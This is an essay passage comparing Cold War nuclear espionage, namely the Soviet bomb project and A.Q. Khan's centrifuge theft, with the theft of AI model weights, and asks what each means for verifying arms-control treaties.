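# Nuclear design espionage and AI weight theft as ways around arms control

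## What arms control tracks and what a thief can take

Nuclear arms control works mainly by tracking material. A fission bomb, the type that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These fissile materials are hard to make and can be weighed, so inspectors can build a system of checks around them. In recent years researchers have proposed similar treaties on artificial intelligence (AI), which would track specialised computer chips instead.

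Espionage offers a way around either kind of treaty, but what a government still needs after the theft differs. A weapon design consists of the drawings, dimensions and procedures for turning fissile material into a working bomb, so a government that steals one must still get the fissile material. An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and together with the code to run them, they make up the working model. A government that steals weights avoids the expense of training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

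This difference suggests a claim with three parts:

1. States that stole nuclear information remained short of fissile material.
2. A state that steals model weights is short of much less, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.
3. Verification therefore has less to track after a theft of weights than after a theft of nuclear information.

The nuclear claim is wrong, or at least too simple, for any state whose stolen papers helped it make fissile material. The claim about weights fails if useful deployment needs nearly as many chips as training did, or if the model is of little use without the people who built it. The conclusion about verification could fail even if both claims are true, since inspectors may still be able to find the smaller number of chips.

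### What a fission bomb needs

Certain heavy atomic nuclei split when a neutron strikes them, releasing energy and more neutrons. In a large enough mass of the right material, those neutrons split further nuclei, and the reaction grows. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain such a chain reaction. But nobody can make a bomb from natural uranium, because it is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the same element with a different weight) that splits readily.

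There are two main routes from ore to fissile material. The first is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, usually in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate it from the heavier uranium-238. The work is slow because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by only about one per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) classes uranium as highly enriched at 20% uranium-235 or above, but weapon builders generally want close to 90%.

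The other route requires building a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in its fuel captures neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so chemists can separate them, a step called reprocessing. The work requires heavy shielding because the used fuel is intensely radioactive.

The design is needed only after this. It has to bring the material together, or compress it, quickly enough for the chain reaction to run a long way before the heat blows everything apart. That is a difficult engineering problem, but the solution can be written down on paper.

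Nuclear spies have been able to steal designs for bombs and for centrifuges. A bomb design doesn't supply the plutonium or enriched uranium needed to build the bomb, but a centrifuge design helps the recipient enrich uranium.

### Why control settled on material

The reasoning behind material control goes back to January 1946, when a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants to study how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was a member. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They had started out looking for an inspection system that would provide security, but concluded unanimously that inspection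 alone could not provide it.

The consultants' main difficulty was that peaceful and military nuclear work share most of their steps. If nations may run enrichment plants and reactors for power, inspectors have to establish what each operator intends. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, an early type of enrichment plant, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a job. They also expected a force that did only police work to fall behind the technology, until it no longer knew what an illicit factory might look like.

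Uranium gave Barnard and colleagues hope, because a bomb programme cannot do without it and rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions. Protection would have been vastly more difficult, they wrote, if atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron. They divided bomb-making into three problems: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quantity and quality, and making a weapon out of it. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over the dangerous activities in all three, including research on atomic explosives. The authority would own or lease the mines and run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Any national mine would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and a prohibited operation is much easier to spot than the misuse of a lawful one.

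The consultants were far less hopeful about knowledge. In their view, the American monopoly consisted of knowledge and physical facilities, and neither advantage could last. They thought handing over the theoretical knowledge might save a rival "a year or so" or no significant time at all, but said a reliable estimate was impossible without knowing the rival's plans. They expected that even a rival with all of the theory would need a major programme lasting many years. This is early support for the idea that information alone leaves a state well short of a bomb, but it is only a forecast, and it covers only theory that fits into a formula or a written note. It does not cover the worth of detailed drawings and plant experience, which the consultants counted as a large part of the American lead.

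The United Nations never adopted the plan. The arrangement that developed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 kept the consultants' choice of what to control. But it left reactors and enrichment plants in national hands and sent inspectors to check them, which is close to what the consultants had rejected.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory.

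The state first declares how much material it has and where, and gives the agency the layout of each facility. Full accounting starts when uranium is pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment, so it excludes ore in a mine.

Inspectors then check the accounts of nuclear material. They count fuel assemblies and containers, measure their contents, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. Between visits, the agency relies partly on seals and cameras. The tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives the examples of a video camera over a store of used fuel and a seal on a reactor component that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. Inspectors also take samples and compare the building with its declared design. The agency then judges whether the state's account is correct and complete.

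How often inspectors must come depends on two numbers. One is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." The other is the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The 2022 edition of the agency's safeguards glossary gives these values:

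| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

About three and a half tonnes of natural uranium contain 25 kg of uranium-235, and no enrichment plant extracts all of it.

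Material control has a weakness unrelated to espionage, because the significant quantity is a planning figure and a bomb may need less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as the minimum for a weapon and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the international value. He estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, with a budget that is already too small.

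The IAEA calculates the conversion times on the assumption that the state already has its conversion plants, has tested its processes, and has built and tested every non-nuclear component of the bomb. The inspection schedule therefore already allows for a state with a working design, so a spy who delivers one does not shorten any deadline in the table. This is probably the clearest sense in which nuclear verification can still work after a bomb design is stolen.

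The system was much weaker against material that a state never declared. Around the start of the 1990s, undeclared material and activities came to light in several states with comprehensive agreements. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies Iraq, which came close to a bomb despite inspections, as the failure that led governments to strengthen the rules. They did so through the Additional Protocol, a second agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to certain kinds of waste, and on exports of items such as reactor-grade graphite. It must also give inspectors short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) also describes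 "complementary" access, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material or resolve inconsistencies in what a state has told them.

Coverage is still partial. According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material, declared or not, remained in peaceful use in only 75 states. Baker finds no known major failure of the two agreements in combination. That is a good record, but it excludes any failure that nobody has discovered.

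None of this controls bomb designs. The Additional Protocol requires states to report some research on enrichment, reactors, reprocessing and similar processes, but not on weapon design. Export rules go a little further for enrichment and reprocessing plants, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting states, restricts both the equipment made for them and the related technology. Governments have therefore tried to keep centrifuge drawings from spreading, but the inspectors' records are of nuclear material.

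### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model is a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's first outputs are nonsense. During training, a computer runs the model on a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word fragment, or token, with the actual one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of chips running for months.

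Once training ends, the weights can stay fixed. Running the trained model to get output from it is called inference, and a single use of it costs very little by comparison. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and inference takes about two per weight for each token of output. Suppose a model has 400 billion weights and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. Then:

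- training takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations;
- one token of output takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) = 8 × 10¹¹ operations.

The computation used to train the model once could instead produce about 45 trillion tokens of output. This estimate is rough because many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and developers now add further rounds of training. But training takes so much more computation than running the model that these details hardly matter for a single user. They matter more for a state that wants to run millions of copies, and how many chips it would need is a separate question.

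In the 1946 scheme, weights belong with the plutonium rather than with the bomb design, because they are the product of the expensive stage of production. Plutonium accountancy detects theft by finding that material is missing, but a thief who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place. At one or two bytes per weight, the model in the example would take up 400 to 800 gigabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary disks.

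Treaty proposals have nonetheless focused on chips and training, for reasons Lilienthal's group would have recognised. Ideas about how to train a model spread easily and nobody can count them. Advanced chips are physical objects, and large collections of them use a lot of electricity and give off heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations, including satellite imagery, power monitoring, customs records and inspections of data centres and chip factories. Most depend in some way on the size of the hardware. Baker likewise limits his analysis to training on thousands of specialised chips, where he thinks verification is most likely to work.

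Wasil and colleagues want to detect unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. A training run might be unauthorised because it exceeds a compute threshold, which is a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations above which a treaty would ban the run or require monitoring. They put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ operations, though this figure dates quickly. A data centre is unauthorised if it exceeds an agreed limit on computing capacity. At least one published draft treaty combines both kinds of limit.

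A compute threshold on training does not constrain a state that has stolen a model's weights unless the state trains the model further, because the original training run took place in another country, perhaps with full permission. A limit on data centres still covers the chips the state uses to run the model, provided it needs enough of them in one place for anyone to notice.

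## The Soviet Union, 1941 to 1949: a copied bomb and a shortage of uranium

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Its designers had copied the American plutonium bomb from papers that spies delivered in 1945, then had to wait for Soviet plants to make enough plutonium. That wait supports the claim that states with stolen nuclear information still lack enough fissile material. But the spies also reported on reactors and enrichment plants, and their information about plutonium helped the Soviet Union get around an American and British attempt to limit its uranium supply.

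### What the spies passed on

The first important report came from London. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists, codenamed MAUD, concluded that about 25 pounds (11 kg) of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and Moscow knew of this by October. David Holloway wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the best-known history of the Soviet project in English. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he names the source as John Cairncross, a British civil servant. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) attributes a September message about the British plans to Donald Maclean of the Foreign Office.

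The Soviet government did nothing with the news at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin did not order a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible until September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the project, saw the intelligence that autumn.

The bomb design came from Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Americans developed it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, three spies worked there without knowing of one another:

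- Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, handed over detailed information on the bomb's construction, with sketches and dimensions.
- Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he began spying, delivered an update on the plutonium bomb in December 1944 and more papers in August 1945.
- David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied drawings and a physical sample from the bomb's triggering mechanism.

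Fuchs and Hall each passed on the implosion design, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. A summary of Holloway's book by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) credits Fuchs with the key information. The second source mattered because Soviet leaders feared that the Americans had planted the design, and people would have died if it had been false. Veterans of the project recalled that Beria kept a list of participants and that the leading scientists were to be executed if the test failed.

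Spies also reported on the production of fissile material. Fuchs and Hall both described ways of separating uranium isotopes. Russell McNutt, an engineer, supplied plans of the enrichment works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, provided data on the Chalk River reactor and 162 micrograms of uranium-235, enough only for laboratory study. *Spies* (2009), by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, draws on notes on the Soviet intelligence archives and puts the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material.

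In July 1943 Kurchatov wrote that he had analysed 237 reports from the United States. Shamberg gives Kurchatov's count by subject: 47 reports on separating isotopes, 61 on reactors, 55 on the chemistry of uranium, 14 on plutonium and neptunium, and only 10 on a bomb. (The remaining 50 are not in the breakdown.) Fuchs had not yet reached Los Alamos, so there was less to report about the bomb itself. Even so, calling this the theft of a weapon design leaves out a large part of what the Soviet Union stole, which was information on making fissile material.

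Some of the help the Soviets received was public. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of its bomb project, partly to define what former employees could discuss. Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) describes how Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide and a checklist of problems. According to Shamberg, the report led them to choose gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through fine filters, as their main enrichment method.

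Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, acknowledged in 1992 that the first Soviet bomb was a replica of the American one. *Klaus Fuchs*, an account of the case by the British security service MI5, also calls it effectively a copy. Khariton and a colleague wrote that the design papers arrived in the second half of 1945 and still took a large amount of experiment and calculation to confirm. Only a few people knew where the design came from, and the rest worked out their parts for themselves. According to Shamberg, the designers had data on the nuclear charge but none on how to detonate it. That is hard to reconcile with what Greenglass supplied, unless his material was of little use or never reached the designers.

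### From ore to plutonium

During the war Kurchatov had few people and hardly any uranium. His laboratory employed 74 people in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. According to The New York Review of Books, he was not free to show the British reports to his colleagues, and experiments stalled for lack of uranium and accelerators.

The country had mined small amounts of radioactive ore since 1908, mostly for radium. According to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021), its scientists had only 1.5 tonnes of uranium at the end of 1940, and nearly all the known deposits were poor and scattered across Central Asia. The government reopened a mine in Tajikistan and searched for more ore in 1943 and 1944, but found no new deposits. In April 1945 the mines had 565 workers, and donkeys and a few camels carried some of the ore down from the mountains. That spring the secret police, who had taken over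 the mines, counted 430 tonnes of available ore. If it was no richer than the ore from the same region in 1949, it held about 200 kg of uranium. Kurchatov needed about 50 tonnes of uranium for his first experimental reactor.

In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Khariton later said Kurchatov had estimated that the find saved a year in building the reactor. Nikolaus Riehl, a German specialist who went to the Soviet Union after the war, helped a plant near Moscow turn uranium into pure metal.

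After that the Soviet Union had to mine. It opened more pits in Central Asia, and in 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. Shamberg reproduces these figures from a Russian history of the mines, in tonnes of uranium:

| Year | Soviet Central Asia | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | no figure | 60.3 |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 135.7 | 446.9 |
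| 1949 | 200.3 | 978.5 |
| 1950 | 258.1 | 1,623.2 |

The columns are not quite comparable, because the first counts uranium in concentrate and the second counts uranium in ore, some of which would be lost in processing. But the foreign mines clearly supplied most of the uranium, about three quarters in 1947 and more than four fifths by 1949. The Central Asian ore was so poor that in 1949 miners had to dig about 2,000 tonnes of it for each tonne of uranium.

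The reactor also needed graphite, which slows neutrons so they split uranium more readily. The graphite had to be very pure, so the Moscow Electrode Plant changed its process and replaced all its equipment. Kurchatov's reactor, F-1, used about 400 tonnes of graphite and 45 tonnes of uranium, and started up on 25 December 1946. Stalin kept the success secret so that foreign intelligence would not learn how close the Soviet Union was to making plutonium.

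F-1 was a research reactor. In March 1946, before it was finished, engineers had begun designing a reactor that could make plutonium in quantity. Construction started the same year at a closed site in the Urals, later called Chelyabinsk-40. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built the complex. The production reactor reached full power on 22 June 1948. It then broke down repeatedly, and engineers shut it down for major repairs from January to late March 1949.

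A second plant, for reprocessing, began work at the end of 1948 and delivered its first product in February 1949. The uranium that went in contained only about 0.01% plutonium. Shamberg estimates that a Soviet warhead contained about 5 kg of plutonium, so the plant had to process some 50 tonnes of uranium for one bomb. At the rates he gives, that would have used nearly 600 tonnes of nitric acid.

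A third plant turned the plutonium into metal. It made its first piece, which weighed 8.7 grams, in April 1949. By early August it had made the two half-spheres for the bomb.

Enrichment went worse, although the spies and the Smyth Report had told Soviet engineers which method worked. They started the first stages of a diffusion plant in 1948. Machines broke down, the gas decomposed inside them, and almost no enriched uranium came out. German specialists inspected the plant but could suggest nothing, because they had never seen one like it. Beria gave the engineers three months to fix it and told them to expect prison if they failed. The plant at first reached only 75% uranium-235, and a separate electromagnetic plant had to enrich the material to above 90%. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb containing highly enriched uranium until 1951. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway,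 2004), a review of a Russian account of the project, adds that the haste in both programmes harmed the environment and the workers' health.

According to official figures that Holloway gives for 1951, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way, and about half of them were looking for uranium or mining it.

### The attempt to corner uranium

The shortage was partly deliberate policy. During the war, the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, which General Leslie Groves, the military head of the American bomb project, used to try to control the world market in uranium ore (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Combined Development Trust*, 2014). The richest ore came from the Belgian Congo. According to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre of the Cold War*, the United States sent spies there to keep the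 ore from Germany and later from the Soviet Union.

In Germany, American troops removed about 1,000 tonnes of uranium oxide, ten times what the Soviet team found, from an area they were about to hand over to the Soviet army. Groves also had a factory bombed that made uranium metal for the German project.

The House Committee on Un-American Activities (1950) heard that American wartime supply officials had licensed exports of uranium materials to the Soviet Union, and that a shipment of uranium oxide had reportedly gone there in 1943.

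In a December letter to Robert Patterson, the US Secretary of War, Groves (1945) reported that the countries in the trust's group controlled 97% of the uranium output of all countries then producing it. He thought Russian ore was far inferior and that the Soviet Union could probably not use it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

He was right about the ore, but the exception he allowed for happened when Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. The 97% also covered only countries that already produced uranium, so it meant less than it seemed to. Looking ten years or more ahead, and ignoring cost, Groves assigned 65% of the large low-grade deposits to Russia and Argentina. He named no deposit in eastern Germany or Czechoslovakia, but he wrote that complete control of the world's supply was impossible. He took 100 tonnes of uranium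 and thorium as the practical minimum for an atomic project, and the Soviet team had found nearly that much in a single German town seven months earlier.

The policy may have had more effect on the choice of bomb. The simplest design, the gun type, fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. It does not work with plutonium, which needs implosion, a much harder design. Gordin argues that the Soviet Union's poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, while separating enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. On this view, without outside help, the Soviet Union might have tried the simpler bomb first and been delayed by enrichment. The stolen papers made plutonium a much safer choice because they contained an implosion design the Americans had already tested.

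This argument is about time and money. The plutonium route used more natural uranium than enrichment would have. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in some seven tonnes of natural uranium. Even an inefficient enrichment plant would have needed less than the 50 tonnes that went into one Soviet plutonium bomb. But the plutonium route avoided a wait for the diffusion plant, and the trouble there suggests that the wait would have been about two years.

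Espionage's role in the choice of plutonium is harder to establish. Kurchatov was writing about plutonium as a bomb material in March 1943, well before the implosion design reached Moscow. But he had been reading foreign intelligence for several months by then, and the MAUD committee's bomb design used uranium. At the least, the spies gave the Soviet leadership good reason to stay with plutonium for the first bomb. The stolen information therefore weakened material control, even though it supplied no plutonium.

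### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union run from nothing to about three years. Holloway wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of two to three years. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs alone had sped up the work by one to two years. He gave no basis for the figure in that report, and he knew little about what had happened inside the Soviet project.

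Georgi Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, gave a similar estimate. In 1989 he told a biographer of Fuchs that the spies had saved "one or two years at most", according to an extract that Salon published. He said Soviet scientists still had to produce the reactors, plutonium and explosives themselves. But Flerov had never seen any of the intelligence, and he had reason to choose a low figure because he was annoyed that former intelligence officers were claiming the credit.

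Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists distrusted the material and rechecked nearly all of it, which may have taken as long as doing the work afresh. He grants that the spies greatly reduced uncertainty. His doubt is reasonable for particular measurements, which a laboratory has to repeat anyway, but less convincing for the bomb as a whole, because testing a design that works is usually quicker than finding one.

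The Soviet Union's own design offers some evidence. Work on it began in the spring of 1948, and Khariton wrote that copying the American bomb had slowed it. By 1949 a group of physicists had shown by calculation and experiment that it would be better than the American one. The Soviet Union tested it in 1951, and it was about half the weight of the copy and twice as powerful. The 1951 date fits the early end of Holloway's range, although by then the designers had a working bomb and an industry to support them. Without the copy, they might have put more people on their own design and finished sooner, or they might have made mistakes that they avoided by copying.

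Khariton's team had solved the design problems by January 1949 and spent the following months testing, but the plutonium parts were not ready until August, the month of the test. A faster design would therefore have gained little, and the stolen design saved time only if a Soviet one would have been ready later than August 1949, which seems likely. Reports that helped with the reactor or the separation plant could have brought the test forward by making plutonium available sooner. None of the estimates separates help with the design from help with plutonium production, so they are a poor measure of what a bomb design is worth on its own.

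Kurchatov estimated that 100 tonnes of German uranium oxide saved a year on the first Soviet reactor, as much time as the lower estimates for what all the spies together saved.

Getting the bomb a year or two sooner may have had large consequences. Stalin refused in 1948 to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but agreed in 1950. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev attribute the change partly to his belief that a Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

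### How the United States found out

No safeguards existed in the 1940s (the IAEA dates from 1957), so the Soviet Union had no duty to declare its uranium or let anyone inspect its reactors. The Soviet case therefore shows what happened when the only controls were on buying and moving ore. It cannot show whether inspectors would have caught a state that was building plutonium plants around a stolen design.

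American officials relied on intelligence and on their own poor estimates of Soviet industry. In 1948 Groves wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skills and scientists to come close to repeating the American project. The Soviet production reactor in the Urals reached full power in June of that year.

The United States learned of the bomb from its fallout. On 3 September 1949, five days after the test, an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Scientists traced the dust to a nuclear explosion, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. By then the Soviet Union had been making plutonium for more than a year.

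## Pakistan: stolen centrifuge designs and a gift of weapon-grade uranium

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole gas centrifuge designs from a European enrichment programme and used them to build an enrichment plant in Pakistan. The stolen designs covered only uranium enrichment, whereas Soviet spies had reported on every stage of a bomb project. By Khan's account, China supplied the weapon design in 1982, along with 50 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. Khan gave China the stolen centrifuge technology in return, so the theft helped Pakistan obtain the Chinese uranium as well as enrich its own.

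### What Khan took from Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the Urenco consortium to enrich uranium for power stations. In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner, where his job was to strengthen the metal parts of centrifuges. Within a week he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, according to *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). He had no clearance, but his employers agreed to the visit, and he went back many times.

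India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, and he had them to himself for 16 days. His questions had already drawn the attention of Dutch intelligence, and in October 1975 FDO moved him away from enrichment work. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

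The contacts may have been as useful as the blueprints. Pakistan had little of the industry needed to make the parts, and Khan could use the list to find suppliers who could make them.

The Dutch authorities never proved the theft in court. A government working party could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it on, but found it plausible that Pakistan had gained through him (*Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, from Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive on nuclear power). A stronger finding, that Khan had been in a position to gather all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge, stayed secret until a radio programme reported it in 2005, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005).

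A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel says the charge rested on two letters in which he asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because Khan had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not pursue the case again, partly because they could not obtain the documents he had taken to Pakistan.

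The centrifuges are better evidence. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how international inspectors saw centrifuges in Iran, one of Khan's later customers, in February 2003 and recognised a Dutch design with distinctive changes. Laufer traces Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, to the German G-1, but Western officials cited by Arms Control Wonk (2006) traced it to a Dutch machine, the CNOR. The Dutch origin fits better with what the inspectors saw.

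### From blueprints to enriched uranium

Pakistan started buying parts four months before Khan came home. In August 1975 a physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Purchases grew over the next few years, and many of the parts came from Dutch firms that Khan knew. The Dutch government's report mentioned an export of 6,500 special hard tubes, according to a cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague in the file *The Khan Affair* (1980).

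Export rules at the time covered enrichment plants and equipment specially made for them. But inverters and metal tubes also have ordinary industrial uses, so a government that wanted to stop a sale first had to work out what the buyer was building. In *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), the Dutch Socialist Party accuses the Dutch government of allowing firms including Philips and Stork to do business with Pakistan. By 2001 the Netherlands had a catch-all clause, which let the government prohibit sales of goods not on any control list. But a court acquitted a Dutch supplier over goods for Pakistan because the government had not promptly told him that the clause applied.

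Khan first worked under the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, but he quarrelled with its staff. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory, with control over enrichment. The laboratory had working P-1 prototypes in 1978 and first enriched uranium on 4 April that year, at Kahuta, less than two and a half years after Khan left the Netherlands.

Making enough uranium for a bomb took much longer. Khan wrote that his laboratory began producing bomb-grade uranium in 1982, and Laufer estimates that it had enough for a first weapon in the mid-1980s, nearly ten years after the theft. The Soviet Union, with a far larger industry and hundreds of thousands of workers, had needed about four years to get from the stolen American design to finished plutonium parts.

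Pakistan's main weakness was its industry. Albright and Hinderstein write that Pakistan could not have developed centrifuges or nuclear weapons without extensive foreign help, and that in 2006 it still depended on imported spare parts, special materials and instruments. Khan boasted that his country had mastered enrichment when it was "unable even to produce bicycle chains or sewing needles." His staff also had trouble making uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges. By about 1985 Pakistan had replaced the first stolen design with one based on the German G-2, which Laufer says could spin twice as fast.

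Outside control worked better against Pakistan's effort to obtain plutonium. Pakistan had a contract with France for a reprocessing plant at Chashma. The United States opposed the deal and cut off aid to Pakistan in September 1977, and in 1978 France drastically slowed the work (National Security Archive, 2004). Buying a complete reprocessing plant requires a willing supplier, which a government can pressure. Khan, by contrast, could buy centrifuge parts from many companies because he already had the drawings that showed how they fitted together.

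Pakistan is a clear exception to the claim that stolen nuclear information leaves a state short of fissile material. It was short for at least six years, but the stolen centrifuge designs did much to end the shortage.

### The exchange with China

Khan's account of the Chinese deal comes from papers he wrote around the time of his arrest and passed to Simon Henderson, a former journalist. R. Jeffrey Smith and Joby Warrick of the Washington Post based a November 2009 article on these papers, and the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009) reprinted the article in full.

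In this telling, Bhutto and Mao Zedong agreed the terms in mid-1976. Khan went to Beijing for Mao's funeral later that year and briefed three senior Chinese nuclear officials on how European centrifuges could help China's lagging enrichment programme. Pakistani teams then helped build a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong in central China. *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his wife*, dated December 2003, says that Pakistan sent 135 planeloads of equipment. It is unclear how much this helped China, which had been working on centrifuges since 1958.

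China repaid Pakistan first with gas for its centrifuges. Khan lists 10 tons of uranium hexafluoride made from natural uranium and 5 tons at 3% uranium-235. About two thirds of the weight of this gas is uranium, so the uranium-235 in it comes to roughly:

- 48 kg in the natural gas;
- 100 kg in the 3% gas.

No plant could have extracted all of the uranium-235, but the total is about three times the amount in the 50 kg of weapon-grade uranium that came later. The 3% gas was also already partly enriched. By the standard formula for enrichment work, and assuming the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, going from 3% to 90% takes about two fifths of the work needed to reach 90% from natural uranium. Khan said the Chinese gas allowed his laboratory to start making bomb-grade uranium in 1982.

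By then Pakistan's leaders feared an Israeli or Indian attack on their nuclear sites. In mid-1982 General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, sent Khan and a general to Beijing to ask to borrow enough bomb-grade uranium for a few weapons. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, agreed. A Pakistani military transport collected the uranium from Urumqi, in western China, as 50 one-kilogram ingots packed in five boxes. According to Khan, the shipment included a blueprint for a simple weapon that China had already tested.

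Khan wrote that the ingots stayed in storage until 1985, when Pakistan had already made a few bombs from its own uranium. He then asked whether China wanted the loaned uranium back. The Chinese replied that Pakistan could keep it as a gift, in gratitude for its help. His laboratory shaped the metal into parts for two more weapons.

If the account is true, no other known nuclear transfer to a state without the bomb came so close to delivering a finished weapon. Pakistan received a tested design and enough uranium for two bombs. The shipment was roughly two of what the IAEA calls "significant quantities" of highly enriched uranium metal, which by the agency's estimate a prepared state could turn into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Pakistan still had to machine the metal and make everything else, including the explosives and the triggering system. The transfer is the closest nuclear parallel to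 a theft of model weights, though China handed the uranium over willingly.

The uranium may have mattered less than that suggests. By Khan's dates, Pakistan held it as a fallback for three years, then used it to add two bombs to the small arsenal it already had. The feed gas probably saved more time, because without it the centrifuges would have had too little to enrich.

According to Pakistan Today's *China provided nuclear weapons designs to Pakistan*, American intelligence concluded in 1983 that Pakistan could develop a nuclear weapon without Chinese help. But it thought Pakistan might need China's designs and test results before it could trust an untested bomb. That seems right, since Pakistan did not test a bomb until 1998. It is less clear how closely Pakistan's weapons followed the Chinese design, because Khan's rivals at the Atomic Energy Commission developed the first generation.

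### How good the evidence is

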